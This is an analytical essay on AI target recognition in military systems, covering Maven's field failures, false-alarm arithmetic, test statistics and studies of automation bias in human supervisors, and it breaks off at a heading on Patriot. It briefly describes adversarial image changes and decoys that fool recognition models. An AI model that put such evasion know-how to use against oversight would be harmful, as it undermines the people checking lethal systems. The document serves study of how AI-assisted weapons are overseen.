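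The best-known military example is a US Air Force test from 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was about 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result can't show which of them caused the errors. The published account also gives no sample size. The test is still useful because it shows a gap between confidence and accuracy, and an operator who saw only the confidence scores would have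 had no warning of the errors.

This also makes it hard to monitor a system after it is fielded. In combat there is seldom anybody to supply the right answers, so performance may have to be estimated from the system's own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows mathematically that common methods of this kind tend to overestimate a radar detector's performance under distribution shift. It proposes comparing the mix of the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data, and treating a large difference as a sign of trouble. That should catch a detector that suddenly reports targets everywhere, but on a battlefield a sudden rise in targets may also mean that an attack has begun.

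Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates them on whether they detect a change and how quickly. It also cites recent benchmarks in which even large models built for aerial and satellite images handled some kinds of shift well and others poorly. A monitor that needs a few hundred images to detect a change could warn intelligence staff in time, but it would be little use to a gun crew with three seconds to respond.

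### Deception, old data and shared flaws

Enemies try to fool target recognition systems by hiding vehicles under nets, putting out decoys and jamming radars. Researchers have also shown that small changes to an image, chosen to exploit a particular model, can change the label the model gives it, even when a person would hardly notice the changes. Zhou and colleagues list this among the threats to radar recognition.

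Ordinary camouflage already hides many targets from automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in an article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front, "because they are all still camouflaged". He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate of missed targets, and it doesn't measure how often the software locks on to the wrong thing.

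Data can also be out of date even when the sensor works. A target database may list a building as a headquarters years after it has become something else, and a camera that recognises the building correctly will confirm the mistake. In the case of the school in Minab, investigators found that a note from an intelligence analyst had gone unnoticed and that military systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Better image recognition alone would not have fixed either fault.

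Recognition models trained on a fixed set of images can also become obsolete quickly, as Pierson (2026) warns in *Sensing the Threat*. Armies keep modifying their vehicles, and while an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, someone choosing targets may need to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), nevertheless regards computer vision as mature and its slow adoption as a strategic weakness.

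When a model has a flaw, every copy has it. Suppose 100 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking an ambulance for a military truck, which gives one error on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more at once would be less than one in ten million. But if the error comes from, say, low sun on a white roof, and the light is like that on 1 per cent of days, all 100 drones may make it on the same day, even though the average is still one error. Human crews also share habits from their training, but rarely so exactly. Defenders of these systems reply that one update can fix every copy, provided somebody notices the flaw and the update reaches every drone.

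### What military tests have found

Most of the published field results concern Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video and later produced the Maven Smart System. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that the early software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia, and the following year identified trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review, adds that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it.

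The software improved where it had data but failed in new environments. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that worked well enough in deserts could hardly recognise anything in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they struggled with snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. A force that can't recognise a wreck may attack it again or misjudge how much of the enemy's army is left.

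| Test or deployment | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maven in Somalia, from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Maven models, Afghanistan to the Philippines | Success rate fell from 70% to 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Experimental Air Force program, 2021 | About 25% right, with 90% confidence | *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* |
| Maven in Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10–30% | The Wire China |
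| Maven against human analysts, published 2024 | Maven about 60%, analysts 84%; Maven below 30% in adverse conditions | Air Force Times |

These percentages measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The Somalia figure is the share of alarms that were false, which depends on how many real targets were present. The 2024 figure, which Air Force Times takes from Pentagon data in a Bloomberg report, is the share of objects identified correctly. Comparisons within a row are more informative. Performance fell by half or more when the terrain or weather changed, and this happened to different models over several years, which is fairly strong evidence for what critics say about brittleness. The figures are weak evidence of how accurate the software is now, because the newest is more than two years old and developers have retrained the models since.

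During the war in Ukraine, the Maven team brought in satellites, collected pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, whose scores then began to recover. Manson points out that this took time, which a force relying on AI in the first days of a war may not have. Training one algorithm can also require 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the NGA has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

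Since then, officials have mostly publicised gains in speed. In May 2025 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that Maven had cut one targeting cell's work in an exercise from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. These are large gains, but a cell can work faster without identifying targets more accurately.

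There has been some progress on recognition itself. The NGA has set accuracy and reliability criteria for recognition models and had accredited two by about May 2025, one of them within Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI Whitworth Says*. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships. Manson reports that an algorithm trained on these images can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, and that its developers demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson also reports that accuracy at sea "is not where anyone would want it to be", and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

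A US Army exercise in 2025 shows why a successful demonstration may prove little about target recognition. In Ivy Sting 2, software identified an old vehicle on a firing range as a tank, which triggered a request for artillery fire. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that soldiers had spent the previous week training the models on the old vehicles in that area, according to ExecutiveGov. The exercise was a useful test of whether a detection can pass smoothly to the guns, but it was a very easy test of recognition because the software had just learned what those wrecks look like on that range. Ellis said that the software did well with single targets and that later tests would try several at once.

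### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate system can raise mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of observed objects that are hostile, is low.

Suppose an air-defence system watches 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and that it labels 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 9.9 of the 10 hostile tracks on average. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is 99.9. That makes about 110 flags, of which about 10 are hostile, so a flag is right about 9 per cent of the time. In general:

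*share of flags that are right = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))*

Here *d* is the share of hostile objects that the system flags, *f* is the share of harmless objects that it flags, and *b* is the base rate. The last one depends on the situation in the sky and not on the system, so the same equipment can be trustworthy in one place and nearly useless in another:

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Flags that are right |
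|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2.4% |

The last row is close to a real case. In the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that American Patriot batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a Pentagon advisory panel, which described this as a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". The batteries had been deployed in anticipation of heavy missile attacks, which would have put them much nearer the top of the table. A later section covers the friendly aircraft they shot down. The top rows describe something like a missile raid on a warship in an area without civilian traffic, where the defenders' confidence in automatic fire is easier to justify.

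Overall accuracy is a poor guide when threats are this rare. A system that labelled all 10,000 tracks harmless would miss every missile, yet it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and score higher than the 99 per cent system.

The value of a flag that is right 9 per cent of the time depends on how it is used. It is an enormous help to an analyst searching a large area, who has 110 tracks to check instead of 10,000 and can tolerate a hundred false alarms. But a weapon that fires at whatever it flags would attack about ten harmless objects for every hostile one. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was first used in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, or 1,000 over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. Analysts can tolerate that many errors because they look at each detection, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in an unsupervised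 weapon.

The obvious remedy is to check the 110 flags with a second sensor. If it were also right 99 per cent of the time and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, about 10 hostile tracks and one harmless one would remain, so a flag would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But such independence is hard to achieve. If half of the false alarms came from something that fooled both sensors, such as a good decoy, the figure would be only about 16 per cent. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, whom Brookings cites, suggests letting an uncrewed machine move closer before it fires, since no one would die if it were lost. A patrolling drone can do this, but a ship's gun protecting a crew can't.

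The alternative is a much lower false-alarm rate. For nine in ten flags to be right in the original example, the system could flag only about one in every 9,000 harmless tracks.

### How many trials are enough

Testers can put an upper limit on a failure rate even when they have seen no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call that value the 95 per cent upper bound, because if the true rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would be less than 5 per cent likely.

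| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

To show that a system flags fewer than one in 9,000 harmless tracks as hostile, testers would need to run it on about 27,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm. Recorded air traffic could supply that many. Nobody can stage 27,000 realistic missile attacks, so estimates of the share of hostile missiles the system misses will always rest on far fewer tests or on simulation.

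Small trials prove very little by this measure. The Fourth Law's drone guidance module scored ten hits out of ten in trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. In combat, the drones later succeeded only 50 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten hits in a row would be about 1 in 1,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. It is more probable that combat was harder than the trials.

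The formula assumes that trials are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If 3,000 images come from 30 flights, and the system tends to get all the images from one flight right or all of them wrong, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. The upper bound is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Trials must also represent the conditions of use. A developer who wants the 1-in-1,000 guarantee separately for four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain and three viewing angles must cover 60 combinations, which takes 180,000 clean trials. Engineers can reduce this number if they have good reason to think that the system performs alike in some combinations, but brittleness makes that assumption risky. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher on autonomous weapons whom Brookings quotes, argues that real battlefields will always vary more than the samples developers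 use to build and check their systems.

### Why the evidence expires

An upper bound from testing describes how often a system fails when conditions arise more or less by chance, but an enemy can create conditions deliberately. If a model fails on one image in 1,000 and the enemy works out what those images have in common, the enemy can try to produce the same conditions in every engagement. The 3,000 clean trials would then no longer predict how often the system will fail in the war. Hiring people to attack the system and look for such weaknesses is well worth doing, but it gives no equivalent of 3/*n*, because a failed search shows only that those people didn't find a weakness.

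Software updates also complicate testing, because trial results apply only to the version tested. Retraining a network to detect tanks in snow can make it worse at detecting them in sand, so strictly speaking the trials have to start again after each update. At 100 live trials a day, 3,000 would take a month, and a team that updated its model every week would never finish. Developers can test each new version on stored recordings in hours, which catches many regressions. But the recordings contain only conditions that someone has already encountered, and once developers have tuned a model on them, a good score on the same recordings is weaker evidence of how well it works.

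A force could avoid this by freezing the model, and Pierson complains that Pentagon approval processes do that while conditions change. Frozen software gradually becomes outdated as the enemy adapts, but weekly updates leave hardly any test record for the version in use. A sensible compromise would be frequent updates for tools whose output analysts check, and infrequent, heavily tested updates for weapons that fire by themselves.

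American purchasing rules offer limited help in choosing. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI programme through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found a workable basis for testing and frequent releases, but weak or missing direction on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance drifts. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, though programme offices had to interpret much of it themselves. Because the study examined documents, it can't show how well actual programmes manage. A later section covers the legal duties to test.

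### Comparing machines with people

Defenders of AI recognition can fairly object that nobody requires a human lookout to pass 3,000 trials. Pierson argues that intelligence agencies hold AI to a higher standard than their own analysts. In the 2024 figures, those analysts were wrong 16 per cent of the time, even though they were looking at pictures and were not under fire.

Speed is the machines' clearest advantage. According to *Point, click, destroy*, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before an American drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software found him in less than one second. In an unsupervised or hurried strike, the 40-second delay might have killed the shepherd. But this is a single case, and the project's supporters had every reason to remember it. It would be stronger evidence with a count of how many bushes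 Maven labelled as people in the same footage.

Some supporters go further. Kraus recounts that a Maven team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot", and that the machine could not be worse than a human. The comparison of 60 per cent with 84 shows that this is not generally true. In 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without any help from Maven, killed ten civilians. Another team member said they would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone video sooner. That is possible, but no one has shown that the software of 2021 would have recognised what the analysts missed.

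The Maven team had trouble settling the question, Manson told The Wire China, partly because it had no baseline for how well people performed. The team also felt the comparison was unfair to the software, which could search far more ground than any person and pass what it found to someone for checking. According to a National Academies study of AI testing for the US Air Force, users can be expected to judge a new system against whatever they had before. That is reasonable, but it requires somebody to have measured how well the old way worked.

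A fair test would give people and software the same tracks or images, including a realistic share of hostile ones, some decoys and some unfamiliar equipment. It would report missed targets and false alarms separately, because a missed target can let a missile through and a false alarm can lead to an airliner being shot down. It would also set a time limit, since an analyst who outperforms the software in a minute might do worse than it in three seconds. The figures of 60 and 84 per cent would be much more informative if they came with the number of seconds people and software each had. The relevant limit is three seconds for a ship's gun and closer to a week for a planned strike on a building.

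The test should also include a person working with the software, because most forces say they will use it that way. The pair could do better than either alone if the person catches the software's errors. Obvious errors, such as a flying school bus, are easy to reject, but those that remain as the software improves may be harder to see. Breaking Defense reported that the mistakes in an Air Force trial of planning software were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. If the person accepts nearly every label, the pair will be slower than the software alone and about as accurate.

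## How people supervise fast automated systems

A person checking software's recommendations makes them safer only by catching some of its mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how well future officers do this. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst, and made it right or wrong at random.

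The cadets were less prone than the public to automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and skill at the task.

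Both groups may be easier to mislead than these rates suggest, because participants whose first answer was already wrong had no need to switch. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If they did about as well in the experiment, wrong advice contradicted the public's first answer only about half the time. On that assumption, when wrong advice did contradict a first answer, the public switched in roughly 35 per cent of cases and the cadets in about 11 per cent.

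West Point's teaching might explain the difference, though the experiment can't show that it does. Cadets knew more about AI than the public, and they switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the army selects its cadets, more than half of those invited did not complete the survey, and the public had answered three years earlier, in 2022.

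### Five steps to stopping an error

To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor has to:

1. notice that the machine is doing something that needs attention;
2. understand what it is responding to;
3. doubt its output if other evidence conflicts with it;
4. decide whether to stop it;
5. act before the weapon takes effect.

If the supervisor fails at any step, the error gets through. A supervisor who succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, would complete all five only 59 per cent of the time. The supervisor must also finish all five in the time available, which was 11 seconds in the earlier example of a fast anti-ship missile.

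The West Point experiment mainly tested whether participants would doubt the system's answers. The screen showed them when to look and what to look at, and they could change an answer without having to stop a weapon. A real supervisor may fail long before reaching the point of doubting an answer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it. An organisation that gives them responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

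### Noticing and understanding

Watching for rare events is tiring, and attention fades. Naval operators who search sonar images for threats on the sea floor may go through an entire set without finding any. People tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and software that marks possible targets can make this worse. Once it has marked one object, the operator may assume there are no others.

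Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty US personnel with formal training in searching sonar images. The participants searched simulated images in four sessions while staying awake for more than 24 hours. They did one session without target-cuing software, while they were alert, and the other three with it. The software missed some targets and raised some false alarms, as real systems do.

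The software did not improve detection. Detection held steady as people tired, but nobody searched without the software while tired, so the experiment can't show whether the software prevented a decline. As they tired, people got worse at judging their own work and became more confident in their false alarms. This matters because commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

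Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as some cadets did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A crew that relies on software to flag incoming missiles may overlook one that the software missed, even if its track is on the screen. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

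The out-of-the-loop problem, the loss of awareness and skill in people who only monitor an automated system, affects the next step, understanding. An operator who has tracked aircraft for an hour knows that one turned back ten minutes ago and that another has a faulty transponder. Someone who has only watched software track them may have to work this out when something goes wrong.

In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, and its pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They did not understand that the aircraft had stalled, and it crashed a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Pilots train for emergencies, and four minutes is far longer than a ship's crew would have against a fast missile. The ship's crew would need to have been following the situation before the alarm sounded, because it would not have time to catch up afterward.

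### Why people accept wrong advice

The public sample in the West Point study came from a larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The pattern supports teaching operators more than the basics, but the differences are modest, and the rates include switches from wrong answers to right ones.

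People deferred to the machine much more often in a simulation of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images one after another for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They then heard or read a robot's opinion, which was random, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

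| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

By the end, the online group was doing worse than chance, even though participants had heard at the start that the robot could be wrong. A humanlike appearance made little difference. A plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box still changed people's identifications 65 per cent of the time. Participants who changed their answers had been less confident in them than those who did not. Participants were also less willing to change an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so the robot swayed them less towards killing than towards sparing.

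Professional experience offers some protection against wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

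### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A system's good advice can make people more likely to accept its later bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Part of the reason is that people who use a more accurate system get less practice at finding errors. If the system errs 2 per cent of the time, an operator who reviews 100 recommendations in a shift sees about two errors per shift. At 0.1 per cent, the operator sees about one every ten shifts and may never learn what a typical error looks like.

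Even a fully alert and rational supervisor would usually defer to a more accurate machine, and so would let nearly all of its errors through. Suppose that the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, that each decision has only two possible answers, and that the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If the machine is right 98 per cent of the time, it will be right in about 84 per cent of their disagreements. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, that figure rises to about 99 per cent.

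Trusting a machine because of its past results is sound only while it remains as reliable as it was. If its error rate jumps in new conditions, the operator's trust is still based on months of good results in the old ones.

### Deciding and acting

A supervisor who doubts the machine's recommendation still needs an alternative. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched an autonomous delivery drone run into ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject every option. A simulated AI disabled actions it classified as unsafe, so different groups could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one.

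Participants with only one action available felt less morally responsible for a crash than everyone else, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible. People with two choices felt about as responsible as people with six. The single-option group also decided fastest and most accurately, but the experiment almost guaranteed their accuracy because the simulated AI always left a correct action available until the last round, when every action led to a crash. Participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, though doing so could not have saved the drone.

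An officer who can only approve or reject a single recommended target is in much the same position as the single-option group. The study suggests that the officer may feel less responsible for the result, but it can't show whether they would also check less carefully. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could restore the feeling of responsibility by adding a useless second option, which would make the supervisor easier to blame without giving them any more control.

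Intervening at the right moment also takes skill. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four tunnels, everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened, which they could do once. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users, who waited until closer to the point where the robot got stuck. The more experienced users knew it could often free itself and gave it time to do so.

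The study is exploratory because it had only five experienced users. Waiting is also riskier with a weapon. A robot stuck in a tunnel can wait for help, but a supervisor who waits for clear proof that a gun has targeted the wrong aircraft may not get it until the gun fires. Nervous novices might stop more wrong shots, but they would probably also stop more correct ones.

### The arithmetic of a veto

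The net effect of a supervisor depends on both kinds of intervention. Suppose the machine errs in a share *e* of its recommendations, and the supervisor catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the correct recommendations. Then:

*share of recommendations that are errors and get through = e × (1 − c)*

*share of recommendations that are correct but blocked = (1 − e) × f*

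If *e* = 2 per cent, *c* = 30 per cent and *f* = 5 per cent, the machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. The supervisor catches 6 of them and lets 14 through, and also blocks 49 of the 980 correct recommendations. Only 6 of the 55 vetoes, about 11 per cent, are justified.

These are illustrative values, but catching 30 per cent of errors is plausible for a difficult task. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists rated between about 20 and 46 per cent of mammograms correctly, depending on their experience. Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

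| Per 1,000 recommendations | *e* | *c* | *f* | Errors that get through | Correct actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 2% | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Supervisor in the example | 2% | 30% | 5% | 14 | 49 |
| Supervisor better at finding errors | 2% | 80% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Supervisor who blocks anything doubtful | 2% | 80% | 30% | 4 | 294 |
| Slightly better machine, nobody checks | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 15 | 0 |
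| Much better machine, supervisor in the example | 0.2% | 30% | 5% | 1.4 | about 50 |

The supervisor in the example, who prevents 6 wrong attacks but also blocks 49 correct ones, is worth having if a wrong attack is more than about eight times as bad as a blocked correct one. That is easy to believe for a planned strike on a building, where a veto usually means a delay and a second look, while an error may kill a family. On a ship under attack, blocking a correct action may mean that nobody shoots down an incoming missile, so supervision could do more harm than good.

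A slightly better machine may bring no benefit if it leads people to stop checking. If the error rate fell from 2 to 1.5 per cent and checking stopped, 15 errors per 1,000 actions would get through instead of 14. A tenfold cut from the original rate would leave only two errors even if nobody checked. At that rate, the supervisor in the example would prevent 0.6 of an error on average and block about 50 correct actions, which would be hard to justify unless the errors were catastrophic.

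Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine can give a false sense of security. But the launch is a favourable case for automation because the Navy controls the conditions and nobody is trying to deceive the computer.

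### When people reject good advice

Some evidence suggests that people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Vincennes, whose crew, they say, rejected the combat system's correct identification of an airliner. Critics of military AI often assume instead that people will approve whatever it recommends.

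The experiment by Kahn and colleagues is poor evidence of how common aversion to AI is. Cadets did not switch to the AI's correct answer in 44.4 per cent of all trials, and the public did not in 45.1 per cent. Only about half of the advice was correct, so people who received correct advice did not switch nearly nine times out of ten. But many of them had presumably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

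A more persuasive Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong aversion to AI, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is apparently the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

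This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. If officers approved 90 per cent of human analysts' targets and 80 per cent of the software's, they would be averse to software but still approve most of its targets. More detail made people more willing to approve the software's targets, which is an improvement only if the detail helps them tell good targets from bad.

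Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored AI labels in one experiment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 trainees controlled a simulated gun while watching video clips of a person approaching or passing friendly soldiers. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, some of which were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed whether the trainees fired when they should. In one set of clips, they made far more mistakes when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle, a confusion that correct labels should reduce. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and a study of 81 people could miss a moderate effect.

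*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, compared how people responded to advice from a robot and from a human on ethical military decisions. People advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may defer to a machine without noticing, so these accounts can't rule out that some did.

False alarms also make people distrust software. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an aid that missed 20 per cent of targets and had a 40 per cent false-alarm rate. When it made mistakes on easy targets, people relied on it less, even though it was perfect on the difficult ones. Users may therefore reject a tool because of its silly mistakes, as special operators in Somalia did with an early version of Maven.

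### What improves supervision

Warning people that AI can be wrong makes them less likely to pick up its errors, at least in the laboratory. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports this effect in experiments where people classified tissue samples, first with a biased AI and then without it. Holbrook's participants had also heard that the robot was fallible, but most of them followed it anyway. A general warning may do little for people who have no other way to reach an answer.

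Experts can be more selective about which machines they trust. In a study described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust within human machine teams*, experienced fighter pilots each monitored four uncrewed aircraft. When one was unreliable, the pilots did not significantly lose trust in the reliable ones. This matters because a supervisor of several machines should watch the faulty one more closely without blocking the rest.

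Organisations also influence what people will trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI for strategic decisions more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. These are senior officers' considered opinions, and a junior operator at the end of a night watch may behave differently.

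Interface design can also help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. These measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. People who have already reached a judgement can compare it with the machine's, but reaching one takes time that a gun crew may lack. A later section covers which design remedies fit which deadlines.

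### From the laboratory to combat

The experiments' results seem to conflict at least partly because participants differed in how well they could check the advice. Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image shown for less than a second, and they deferred to the advice most of the time. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australian trainees could see what the person was carrying. Both groups mostly trusted what they saw. The radiologists could also see the mammogram, but it was hard enough to read for a confident suggestion to mislead them. Other differences, such as training and warnings, may also have contributed.

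Supervisors of fast weapons are often in a position more like that of Holbrook's participants than that of the Australians. An air-defence officer usually can't see the aircraft, and the track and label on the screen may come from the same software whose recommendation the officer is supposed to check. A drone pilot with clear video is better placed to check a recommendation. But Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, so their rates of 58 and 67 per cent should not be taken as estimates of what crews do.

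In combat, fear and fatigue may also make people rely more on a machine, while the prospect of killing civilians may make them more careful, as it apparently did in Israel. Most of the experiments tested people alone, but crews have colleagues who can object and commanders who set the rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that a force can tell its personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the procedure is at fault rather than the operator. Horowitz and Kahn describe something similar among Patriot missile crews in 2003, whose established practice favoured automatic settings. Reports that Israeli officers approved some targets in about twenty seconds may likewise reflect orders and workload more than individual trust in software.

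These experiments differ most clearly from real use in their error rates. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time at West Point and in Holbrook's simulation, and 30 per cent of the time in the later part of the radiology experiment. No force would knowingly field a weapon that was wrong so often, and people who rarely see errors may be worse at catching them. Researchers use high error rates because realistic ones would require very large experiments. To observe 100 errors from a system that errs once in 1,000 recommendations, they would need about 100,000 recommendations, or 1,000 shifts of 100 each.

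## The Patriot shootdowns and other air-defence errors

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Army has kept its inquiries classified, so most of the public evidence comes from two other reviews. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its review in 2005. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the other review at the request of the general commanding Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre. He described it in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two reviews largely agree, but they are not fully independent because both drew on the Army's inquiries.

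### How Patriot chose its targets

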